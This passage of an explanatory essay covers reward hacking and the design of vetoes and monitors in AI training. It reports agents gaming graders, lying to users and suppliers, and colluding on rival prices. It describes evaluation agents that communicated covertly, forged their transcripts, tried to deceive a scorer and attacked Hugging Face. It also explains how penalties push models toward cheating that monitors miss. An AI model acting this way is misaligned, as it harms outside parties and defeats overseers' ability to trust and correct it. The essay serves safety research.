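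Ordinary software tests have a milder version of the same weakness. *Truthgate* (2026) points out that the benchmark SWE-bench runs its tests on the files the agent leaves behind, which a cheating agent controls. Mantas Mazeika, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, gave IT Brew an example from freelance work, where an agent might use an image generator to fake a picture of a 3D model. A client who looks only at the picture may think the model exists.

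### How much the reviewer reads

The detection probability d depends on what the reviewer gets to read. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) counts a run as a confirmed hack if it reaches the target score and a separate check of its method shows how it cheated. A confirmed hack counts as an evasion only if a panel that reads just the submitted work clears it.

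The paper describes the trade-off with a curve called the detection frontier. Each strategy a earns a reward r(a) and has a detection probability d(a). For any level of reward r, the frontier is:

φ(r) = min{d(a) : r(a) ≥ r}

This is the lowest risk of detection at which the agent can earn at least r. The paper assumes that earning more reward always raises this risk, and that each additional unit of reward raises it by at least as much as the one before.

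An example with invented numbers shows why it matters how much the reviewer reads. Suppose that honest work scores 0.2 out of 1, that cheating can raise the score to any level r, and that a veto reduces it to zero. If the reviewer catches the cheating with probability φ(r), the expected score is r × (1 − φ(r)). When the reviewer reads the full record, φ(r) might be r². The agent then does best by cheating up to a score of about 0.58, where the reviewer catches it a third of the time and the expected score is 0.38. When the reviewer reads only the submission, φ(r) might be r²/5. The agent then does best by cheating all the way to 1, for an expected score of 0.8. Reading the full record reduces the cheating in this example, but cheating still has a higher expected score than honest work.

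The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, built a language-model tool to search the logs of its agent evaluations. The tool found agents looking up solutions and exploiting the grader. NIST also cites a test by Scale AI in which blocking access to the site that hosted many benchmarks lowered models' performance by about 15%.

### Rewards and morals in text adventures

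Researchers measured harmful means in games before agents could do much office work. *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text adventures with more than half a million scenes. The player chooses between options and earns points for achievements in the story. Language models labelled the scenes for harms such as deception, theft and injury, so the researchers could score the player's conduct throughout the game separately from the result.

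*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) summarises Pan and colleagues' finding that agents trained to maximise reward often reached their goals by unethical actions. Pan and colleagues also made language-model agents less harmful, either by instructing them to behave morally or by using a classifier to lower the value of actions it judged immoral, though the agents tended to earn fewer points.

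The games were fiction, and a story about court intrigue may give the player few ethical ways to win. The experiment shows that rewards for achievements can favour harmful paths, but it is weak evidence about what a coding agent would do at a real company.

### Meeting a target at work

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (December 2025) examined the question in office and production work, using 40 scenarios that each have a multi-step task and a performance target. In one version of each scenario, the instructions order the agent to get the result by breaking a rule. In the other, the agent is under pressure to meet the target but isn't told to break a rule. Comparing the two versions distinguishes violations the agent was ordered to commit from those it chose itself.

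Twelve models broke constraints in 1.3% to 71.4% of cases, with nine of them between 30% and 50%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one of the most capable models tested, had the highest rate. When later asked to judge such actions separately, the models often recognised them as unethical, so ignorance of the rules can't explain all the violations. Much newer models have since replaced these twelve, so the range of rates is more useful than how the models ranked.

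Vending-Bench, from the company Andon Labs, has an agent run a simulated vending-machine business for a year and scores it on its final bank balance. The agent's instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise that balance. In *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged a final balance of about $8,000, compared with about $5,500 for the previous leader, Gemini 3 Pro.

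Some of that money came from dishonesty. The agent promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and it misled suppliers while negotiating prices. In a version with competing businesses, it organised an agreement with its rivals to keep prices up. Each unpaid refund left the balance higher, so deception raised the score just as good management would. The instruction to do "whatever it takes" encourages some of this, and Andon Labs saw signs that the model knew it was in a simulation. A developer could easily change the instruction, but withholding refunds would still leave the balance higher.

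### Attacking targets outside the task

In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute gave models cybersecurity tasks in a fully simulated network and recorded whether they attacked systems outside the task. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for these supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim by tampering with software that the victim gets from someone else.

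The institute ran the test with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, so the 29.2% figure is closer to a measure of how the policy tends to behave without a filter. It is not an estimate of what customers would see, because the classifiers might have blocked many of the attacks in the released product.

A model that recognises a simulation might also behave worse than usual because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Financiarul reports that in an outside assessment by Apollo Research, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning identified the situation as an evaluation in about 41% to 51% of cases, depending on how much the model reasoned.

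*CheatBench* (2026), which covers ten categories of work, found that the task's wording, the available tools and the grader's behaviour all affected how often agents cheated.

### Unsolvable tasks and a message board

In July 2026, agents did serious harm outside a simulation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. Each agent had to break into a piece of practice software through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a string of characters that proves success. According to the instructions, any other approach would fail.

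The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, and the three spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers for the test.

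Many of the tasks had no solution. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into through the specified weakness. This was unintentional, since it is often hard to tell in advance whether a weakness is usable. Agents with impossible tasks began searching widely for ways to cheat, and some noticed that they could leave messages for one another through a shared internal system for installing software, even though OpenAI had meant to keep every agent isolated.

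About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the resulting message board in less than a week. At first they mostly asked for help, but later they mostly shared ways to cheat, handed out assignments and warned one another about mistakes that could spoil a cheat.

### The effort to get cheats accepted

According to Greenblatt's summary of the findings, the agents had a cheat that worked for every task within four hours. It let them produce the correct flag without breaking into anything, and they would have received full marks if they had simply submitted it.

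They held back because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that, as a second check, a scorer would read the record of each run to see how the agent got its flag. The belief was reasonable. Jingxuan He, one of the benchmark's creators, told Doan and Anderson in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm* that his team had expected models to look for shortcuts and had built a mechanism to detect them. But as far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI's version of the test didn't include this check.

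So the agents spent days trying to deceive a reviewer that didn't exist. They worked on replacing the practice software with a version they could break into, altering the records of their runs, and tampering with the scoring. The agents called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag, because the flag's early appearance in the record would give that agent away. Some poisoned agents tried to delete the evidence.

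The agents partly succeeded in falsifying the record. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contain a command that isn't the one the computer ran, or an output that the real command didn't produce. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot, though a more skilful forgery would be harder to find. The agents also had to prepare each forgery with steps that remained in the record.

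The agents made almost no effort to disguise their written reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. One possible explanation Wijk and colleagues offer is that OpenAI tries not to train on the reasoning. Much of what they learned about the agents' motives came from that reasoning.

The agents cheated even though they expected a check. Expecting it seems to have turned a simple cheat, which would have harmed nobody outside OpenAI, into a large effort to falsify evidence. This casts doubt on the hope that the threat of a veto will keep agents honest. However, the agents weren't compared with others that expected no check, so it's unclear how much of the effort would have happened anyway.

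### Harm to an outside company

The agents attacked Hugging Face because they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs, which might contain clues about the scorer. Many of them already had a flag or believed that their task had no legitimate answer, although early reports said the motive was to steal the answers. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that Cotra observed the agents kept coordinating after they had what they needed to cheat, and turned their attention to the system that would score them.

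About 700 agents took part. Of 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined quickly. In their reasoning, they often acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the shared research on cheating and because they were generally inclined to help the other agents. At least one refused, and it described the activity as malicious in a passage of its reasoning quoted on the forum LessWrong.

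*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes an experiment with groups of agents in which one cheater led 61 of 80 other agents to cheat. When an honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, only 12 did, and after a second warning only 2. Encouragement from the cheater made no difference. But in a related experiment, once the test had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, apparently because a successful example was more persuasive than an objection.

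By July 12, the agents had reached private database records and private code repositories at Hugging Face and had shared some of the contents on the board. They had also taken over a computing environment belonging to a customer of another company, Modal, and used it as a base. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion three days later, before it knew who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face went to the police. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

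All four kinds of harmful means appear in this incident. The agents harmed third parties (Hugging Face and Modal's customer). They knew they had exceeded their authority, and they forged parts of their own records. Their deception mostly targeted the automatic scorer, but at least one agent also tried to deceive people. It used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to a private code repository at Hugging Face and described the change as something harmless.

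The investigators nearly missed that last case too. They had too many transcripts to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, and its first account of the episode didn't make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. They found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. An AI reviewer in a training run could make the same mistake, even if it had the full record.

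Checking the result would have revealed none of this, since a submitted flag is the same string however the agent got it. He, the benchmark's co-creator, said that models had cheated on ExploitGym before but had stayed inside the test environment. OpenAI could have learned more from its own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or didn't act on, and says that the agents also got into other outside environments. Financiarul adds that two employees had emailed managers months earlier to warn that new models weren't adequately monitored during tests.

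### The same score for honesty and for getting caught

The scoring that Brad Knox and two co-authors criticised gave the same failing mark for admitted failure and detected cheating, which may partly explain why the agents persisted. The agents' messages give some support to this. Agents that recruited others for risky experiments looked for those that had already lost their own chance of success. One recruiter told a poisoned agent that it had no score left to lose and that its sacrifice could help hundreds of others. Another agent considered tampering with the scorer just before it submitted its work, but gave up the plan after estimating that the attempt would help in less than 5% of cases and had more than a 10% chance of ruining its own result. That agent, at least, responded to what it stood to lose, and a lower mark for cheating might have restrained it earlier.

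The scoring can't be the only reason, though. Just before shutting down, some agents set up programs that would later send the others information about the scorer. They expected no benefit to their own score and described the act as altruistic. A heavier penalty on each agent's own result would have done little to deter them.

Another explanation is that the agents had no acceptable way to stop. The newsletter EHO Musings complains that they had about a week and a seemingly unlimited budget, and argues that a progress summary every 24 hours would have exposed the cheating. Such summaries would take little effort, but they would work only if the agents wrote them honestly or someone checked them against the record.

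### An evaluation rather than a training run

The incident took place during an evaluation, in which scores go to researchers and don't change the model. It therefore shows how trained agents behaved under certain conditions, but doesn't prove that outcome rewards or any other specific part of their training caused the behaviour.

There are reasons to suspect that training caused the behaviour. OpenAI's technical report traces the agents' unplanned communication to May. CyberScoop says the company concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (the models' tendency to do what people want) as of security. The programmer Simon Willison argued in August that the timing was key to understanding the incident, because the behaviour first appeared while OpenAI was training a new model with a reward signal. A notice from Situational Intelligence goes further and says OpenAI's report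 found that the models had been inadvertently trained to cheat and to communicate, but the notice is a one-paragraph summary and therefore weak evidence about causes.

Wijk and colleagues couldn't settle the question because OpenAI had limited their investigation to the incident itself, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training. One OpenAI researcher told them that the agents had been trained to cooperate, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers on a message board, but the investigators didn't test this.

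According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to investigate whether misconduct can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs, and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. Researchers could, for example, give the same impossible tasks to copies of the model saved before and after each stage of training. That would be difficult in this case because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the main model involved and closed it to research.

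People also disagree about what the agents did wrong. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, told Fortune (2026) that they had followed their goal in the cleverest way they could think of and never departed from it. OpenAI described their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. Both descriptions can be right, because the agents pursued a high score when they had been instructed to do something narrower. An outcome reward measures only the score, so the rules about how to achieve it have to come from the veto or from elsewhere in training.

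### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Two months later, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of related faults. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The model exceeds its authority when it goes ahead without permission, and its less honest reports about its own work deceive people. Neither fault necessarily makes the finished work worse, so a model could have both and still do well on tests of ability. OpenAI found them because it had tested for conduct as well as results. UA.News reports a low rate of reward hacking for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI has fixed these faults. The test measured how often a model got a high score without doing the task, so a model that did the task without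 permission would pass.

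## What does training do with the harms a veto misses?

A veto removes the reward only from violations the reviewer recognises, so training can make the violations it misses more common. If the reviewer stays the same while the policy changes, the policy will tend to move towards those missed violations. The Road Runner agent did this when it found a way to die that the Blocker didn't recognise. The case for splitting the feedback assumes that misses stay rare, so it is weaker if this tendency is strong.

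### From 1% to 82%

Suppose a model works honestly in 90% of its attempts at a task, takes a blatant shortcut in 9% and takes a subtle one in 1%. Honest work passes the automatic check 20% of the time, and a shortcut that escapes the reviewer passes 90% of the time. The reviewer vetoes 99% of blatant shortcuts, 5% of subtle ones and no honest work. A veto cancels the outcome reward and subtracts a penalty of λ = 1.

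The expected reward for a shortcut is (1 − d)q − dλ, as before:

- honest work: 0.2
- blatant shortcut: 0.01 × 0.9 − 0.99 = −0.981
- subtle shortcut: 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.805

A developer could use the reviewer only to filter out vetoed attempts, without any training. Blatant shortcuts would almost disappear, but subtle ones would still make up about 1% of the remaining attempts.

Training also changes how often the model tries each kind of work. If training reaches its optimum, it multiplies each starting share by exp(expected reward / 0.1) and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The factor is about 7 for honest work and about 3,100 for subtle shortcuts.

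| | Honest | Blatant shortcut | Subtle shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Vetoed attempts dropped, no training | 98.9% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Trained to the optimum with the veto | 18% | under 0.1% | 82% |
| Trained to the optimum without a veto | 0.8% | 89.3% | 9.9% |

The veto does some good, since without it the model would take shortcuts in 99% of attempts. But it makes subtle shortcuts about eight times as common as they would be without it. If a subtle shortcut does more damage than a blatant one, perhaps because nobody repairs it in time, the veto could leave the developer worse off.

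The training records would look encouraging, because the share of attempts that the reviewer vetoes would fall from 9% to 4% and the share that pass the check without a veto would rise from 19% to 74%. But about 95% of those passes would come from subtle shortcuts. The reviewer would catch 90% of all shortcuts at the start and only 5% at the end, without getting any worse at recognising either kind of shortcut.

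### What the constant stands for

The 0.1 is the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model, usually written β. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used the same value as their default. With this penalty, training maximises:

E[R] − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π/π₀) over the policy's attempts. The divergence is zero when the policy and the starting model are identical and grows as they move apart. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one kind of work to another can't improve the total, so R − β log(π/π₀) must be the same for every kind of work. Solving for π shows that each kind's share is proportional to its starting share multiplied by exp(R/β).

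The result is very sensitive to β:

| β | Subtle shortcuts at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 4% |
| 0.2 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 82% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% |

A large β also holds back the learning the developer wants. At β = 1, blatant shortcuts still appear in about 3% of attempts, although the reviewer catches nearly all of them. If the developer drops the drift penalty, as many developers of reasoning models have done, the optimum consists entirely of subtle shortcuts, and only the length of the run limits how close the policy gets to it.

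These percentages are not forecasts, because a real run may stop well before the optimum. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so a β of 0.1 restrains the policy less where rewards are larger. The example also assumes that the policy can choose a kind of work but can't influence whether a particular attempt passes.

### How a filter becomes an optimiser

In the example, dropping vetoed attempts is harmless only because no later step selects for success. If the developer also dropped the failures and retrained the AI on the remaining attempts, as in the earlier model of record deletions, each round would multiply the odds of a subtle shortcut by about 4.3. After four rounds, subtle shortcuts would make up 79% of attempts.

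Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse the same problem in a setting with no training. Many systems generate N responses to a question, discard those that a safety model rejects, and show the user the remaining response that a reward model scores highest. The safety model mistakenly accepts some unsafe responses, and choosing the highest-scoring response can make the user more likely to see one of them than if the system picked at random from the accepted responses.

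Suppose 1% of responses are unsafe, pass the safety model and score higher than any safe response. If the user sees the highest-scoring of N responses, the chance that it is unsafe is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 63% for 100 responses and 99% for 500. Improving the safety model delays this but doesn't prevent it. If it cut the share of these responses to 0.1%, reaching the same probability would take about ten times as many samples. This assumes the unsafe responses score highest, which won't always be true, but it's a natural worry with outcome rewards because a shortcut often earns the reward more reliably than honest work.

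### Vetoes on feedback from simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested vetoes on a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The reward was a user's approval, which is easier to exploit than a software test. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. Each round of training used the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as examples to follow and the worst-rated sixteenth as examples to avoid.

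The conversations covered therapy, advice about risky choices, political questions and bookings. At first, the model behaved well in nearly all of them. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to encourage users who wanted approval for things like drug use or theft, and to agree with extreme political views. When only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify those users and treated the others properly. In one variation, the two groups differed only in their favourite colour, and the model learned to tell them apart by it.

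The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before each round of training. They compared four versions:

- **Normal:** the veto model answered a general question about whether the behaviour was harmful.
- **Constitution:** it judged the behaviour against a set of written principles.
- **Five-point:** it rated the harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers removed any conversation that scored above 2.
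- **Negative training:** it answered the general question, but vetoed conversations joined the examples to avoid instead of being dropped.

The first three versions are filters, and the fourth works more like a penalty. Vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits of the five-point scale and negative training weren't additive.

The most worrying result came from the booking task, where the tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give low ratings when the model admitted the error, so without a veto it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. With a veto, it stopped lying about this but learned to steer users away from booking at all. The veto model struggled to recognise this subtler behaviour, even though it could see the error and its instructions gave hiding errors as an example of deception.

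The filter worked much better in the therapy and political conversations, where those that passed were far less harmful than the model's average output. The model still learned to behave harmfully. Williams and colleagues conclude that it could learn this from borderline cases that the veto model classified as harmless. In the worked example, only violations that the reviewer misses can spread, but in a real model, training on mildly flattering advice may also make seriously harmful advice more likely.

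They also tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

The users were simulated, the booking tool failed every time, and the model is small and old by current standards. Williams and colleagues present the experiments as evidence that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, not as an estimate of how common it is.

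### When a lie detector produces honesty

Cundy and Gleave studied a different kind of reviewer, a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity. They found that training with one can make a model either honest or just better at lying undetected.

The researchers created about 65,000 examples in which an AI assistant has some background information and a user asks about it. In one, the chief financial officer of an app company asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the company's internal log shows that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. Each example has a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicts the background. They trained the detector on 5% of the examples and used it to score the answers in the rest. A truthful answer earned 1, a lie the detector caught earned −1, and a lie it missed earned 2.

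The researchers trained a reward model on preferences based on these scores, then used it in group-relative training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When the detector caught 95% of lies, 8% of the trained model's answers were deceptive. When it caught 57%, 93% of answers were deceptive, and almost all of those escaped the detector. The lying rate rose abruptly to above 85% once the detection rate fell below roughly 70% to 75%.

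A detector that caught 57% of lies wasn't good enough, probably because its mistakes weren't random. It reliably missed some kinds of lie, and the policy could learn to favour those. If the detector had caught every lie with the same probability d, lying would have earned 2 − 3d on average, which is more than the truth earns only when d is below a third. The threshold would then have been much lower, and catching 57% of lies would have been enough.

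The result also depended on the size of the drift penalty (β) and on whether the model learned from its own attempts. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a β below 0.05 led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, and raising β brought lying down towards zero. When the detector caught about 90%, β mattered much less. The researchers also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs of answers, so the model can't learn from how its own lies score. At realistic detection rates, DPO kept lying below 25%. However, it usually produces less capable models, and outcome rewards are useful largely because the model learns from its own attempts.

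The experiment used one dataset, a formula in place of human labellers, and a starting model that already had some training in honesty. Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI also found evasion when they penalised signs of cheating in a model's visible reasoning.

### A penalty that moved the cheating elsewhere

The closest experiment to the worked example is in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), by Ward, Hu and colleagues. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target. The model submitted both its answer and the code that tested the answer, so it could cheat by changing the code. The researchers deliberately used a monitor that detected only one kind of cheating.

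Before reinforcement learning, the model used the visible kind of cheating in 2.0% of attempts and one of the invisible kinds in 1.6%. Training with no penalty made the visible kind dominant. When the researchers penalised every attempt that the monitor flagged, visible cheating disappeared, but invisible cheating rose to about 26% of attempts. Ward and colleagues point out that a developer who could detect only the visible kind might conclude that the model had stopped cheating.

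Changing the size of the penalty made little difference, since a penalty can't affect cheating that the monitor never flags. If the reviewer catches even a few cases, as in the worked example, a large enough penalty could work in principle. With a detection rate of 5%, the penalty λ would have to be about 13 to remove the incentive for subtle shortcuts. But if the reviewer also vetoed more than about 1.5% of honest work by mistake, a penalty that large would make working honestly worse than doing nothing.

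### Random errors are easier to live with

At the start of the worked example, the reviewer catches about 90% of all shortcuts. If it instead caught 90% of each kind, deciding each case independently, a model trained to the optimum would take shortcuts in fewer than one attempt in 100,000. So the same average detection rate can produce a model that almost never takes shortcuts or one that takes them 82% of the time, depending on whether the misses follow a pattern the model can learn.

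Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this idea in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems with a loophole that let it bypass the tests. One monitor was a large language model judge, and the other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activity. When either monitor was used to set a penalty, most runs still ended in cheating. The researchers also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real ones that had been equally or more accurate before training.

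In another task, the model wrote short biographies and could raise its score by inventing details. The probe caught 68% of the violations in its own training data, but only about 30% of those that appeared as the model learned to cheat. A penalty based on the first figure would have been too low.

Wong and colleagues also compared penalising flagged rollouts with dropping them. Light penalties didn't stop the cheating. Heavier penalties suppressed more of it but increased the risk that the model would learn to get past the monitor. Under the harshest penalty, 40% of runs collapsed into wrong answers. Dropping rollouts flagged by the probe did not shift the model's internal activity away from what the probe could recognise, but the model still learned kinds of cheating that the probe had missed from the start. Dropping rollouts flagged by the language-model judge brought no benefit.

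Penalizing vetoed episodes rewards the policy for finding new ways past the reviewer. Dropping them from training instead may remove much of that incentive, but the outcome reward still favours any violation the reviewer already misses.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) offers some evidence that training against a reviewer doesn't always increase missed harm. Reinforcement learning against a safety judge called Jev made models safer by the usual overall measures, but results for missed harms were mixed. In the main run, their rate fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts. In two other runs, measured with a different reference model, the rate rose both times, once significantly, from 0.95% to 2.01%.

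Some of those apparent misses may have been false alarms by the comparison models. Two people labelled 200 responses from the end of training. Of the responses that Jev had confidently passed but another safety model had flagged, only 13.3% were harmful according to the final human labels. The two people often disagreed about these cases, so that figure is uncertain too.

### Catching more of the violations

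The most direct response is to improve the reviewer. In the worked example, catching 25% of subtle shortcuts instead of 5% would reduce their final share from 82% to about 10%, and catching 40% would keep it below 1%. The reviewer can be imperfect as long as its remaining misses are random. If it still misses one kind of subtle shortcut every time, that kind can spread.

Cundy and Gleave, whose results support this reply, recommend detection rates above 90%. Wong and colleagues found that a good score before training didn't ensure that a judge stayed accurate during training. Their four language-model judges performed similarly on a test beforehand, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during training. The trained model solved 19.4% of problems with the best judge and 12.7% with the judge used in most of the experiments. Letting the judges reason before deciding helped one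 of them and made another worse.

For the biography task, the first judge did not reduce invented details. The researchers then used a more capable judge, flagged more of the doubtful cases and added easier biographies, which together fully suppressed the problem. Easier tasks help differently, by letting honest work earn more reward. On the programming problems, every unmonitored run ended in cheating when the model could initially solve about 20% of the problems, compared with 60% of runs when it could solve about half. In the worked example, raising the honest pass rate from 20% to 50% cuts the final share of subtle shortcuts to 19%.

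### Staying close to the starting model

A stronger drift penalty limits how far a rare violation can spread. Cundy and Gleave tested this and found that it worked, most clearly when the detector was mediocre. Wachi and colleagues also prove a general limit. If κ is the unsafe share of the responses that pass the filter, the unsafe share after selection differs from κ by at most:

√((C − 1) × κ × (1 − κ))

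C measures how strongly the final choice concentrates on particular responses. Its minimum is 1, when the system picks at random from everything that passed. If κ is 1% and C is 2, the final unsafe share can't exceed about 11%, no matter how many responses the system generates. Even when C is 1, the share stays at 1%, so keeping C low limits the growth of missed harms but doesn't remove them.

The drift penalty isn't reliable on its own. Wong and colleagues used one, and most of their runs with a basic monitor still ended in cheating. The penalty also helps only if the starting model is fairly well behaved. Cundy and Gleave doubt that penalties as strong as those in their study would be practical for frontier models.

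### Updating the reviewer

If the policy learns a violation the reviewer misses, the developer can collect examples of it and retrain the reviewer. Wong and colleagues tested one such update. They trained a new probe on cheating from three earlier unmonitored runs, then repeated those runs with the probe in place. None of the repeated runs ended in cheating.

The new probe also suppressed cheating in seven runs it had no examples from. In those runs, however, the model's internal activity shifted away from what the probe could detect, by about as much as it had with the original probe, so the cheating might have returned if training had continued. Like the retraining of the Road Runner Blocker, this was a single correction. Neither experiment shows what happens when a developer keeps updating the reviewer throughout a long run and the policy keeps adapting.

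The developer also has to find the examples. Zhao and colleagues' search for bad outputs wouldn't help with the subtle shortcut, because it favours outputs with low rewards and this shortcut earns higher rewards on average than honest work. To find it, the developer needs information from something other than the reward, such as a careful audit of rollouts that passed.

### Checks that stay out of training

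Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping at least one monitor out of the training process, much as OpenAI keeps its live monitors separate from the reward. They found some support for this in their own detector's scores. Many of the lies it missed still scored well above truthful answers, so a stricter threshold could have caught them, though with more false alarms.

Separate checks can still share the same weaknesses. Wong and colleagues trained three models against one judge, whose accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in training, fell by 30% to 34% on the same models' output. A held-out check therefore needs to work differently from the reviewer, and another company's language model may not be different enough. The check also needs to cover the situations used in training, because Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for flattery and toxic language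 barely detected the harm their models had learned.

Ward and colleagues tested a way to use the monitor in training without letting it affect the reward. They added two small sets of parameters to the model. Training updated only one set when the monitor flagged an attempt, and both sets otherwise. After training, they removed the set trained on the flagged attempts. They also trained the other set by itself on a separate programming task where cheating was impossible.

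On the arithmetic puzzles, this reduced cheating of every kind to nearly zero, even though the monitor recognised only one kind. On a version of the puzzles that didn't allow cheating, the final model's success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. When the researchers added the same parameters but ignored the monitor, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts, so the monitor did help.

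The method avoids rewarding the policy for evading the monitor, but unflagged cheating can still earn the outcome reward. In this experiment, the kinds of cheating the monitor couldn't detect never became common, perhaps because the detectable kind was already an easy way to score. If the violation that earned the most reward had been undetectable, training would have reinforced it in both sets of parameters, and removing one set might not have eliminated it.

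## Which changes to the design catch more?

A larger penalty can't discourage a violation that nobody flags. Audits can correct a verifier's mistakes, but only the kinds auditors find. Changing the instructions in training limits how far cheating spreads without reducing the reward for it. Other proposals change the design itself. A developer can give feedback on each step, stop later success from rewarding earlier actions, reward an agent for admitting what it did, give the reviewer an AI assistant, or train a second model to tell the agent's work from a person's.

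### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Step-by-step feedback has been studied the longest. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared it with outcome feedback on school mathematics problems, using a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. The outcome version learned from its own solutions that reached the right final answer, while the process version learned to imitate every step of human-written solutions. Human annotators then looked for mistakes in solutions whose final answers were correct.

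| Feedback and method of choosing among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a reasoning error |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome, majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process, majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome, reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Process, reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

The two kinds of feedback led to similar final answers but different reasoning. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. The outcome-trained model multiplied six by two because "there are 2 days in a day", and got the right answer, twelve.

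The annotators often disagreed, so the error rates in the last column are rough. For the two majority-vote models, the rates are 7.9% and 4.8% when counting only mistakes that both annotators marked, and 31.7% and 18.0% when counting mistakes that either marked. The process-trained model has the lower rate under either method.

Better reasoning also made wrong answers easier to screen out. When a reward model withheld the 30% of answers it scored lowest, the error rate on the rest fell about fivefold for the process-trained model and threefold for the outcome-trained one.

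The reward model was trained only to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer, yet its scores agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Training the policy against this reward model, instead of directly on final answers, cut reasoning errors from 12.4% to 5.5%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step was easier for the reward model than working out the answer.

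They don't expect this to hold for every kind of work. In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so a reward for right answers also favours right steps. Elsewhere, bad behaviour can improve the result, as when an assistant manipulates users into saying they are satisfied.

Process feedback also takes more work to collect. An outcome label took between one and four tokens per question, while a written solution took hundreds. For some tasks, the reviewer would also need rare expertise. A program can score a computer chip's layout by its area and power use, but only a chip designer could judge each decision behind it.

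### Step checkers since 2025

Outcome rewards still reinforce bad steps in newer models. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used another language model to judge the steps in about 1,000 mathematics solutions by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Half of the solutions with a correct answer contained at least one wrong step. About half of the steps in the failed solutions were right, but outcome-based training would still discourage them.

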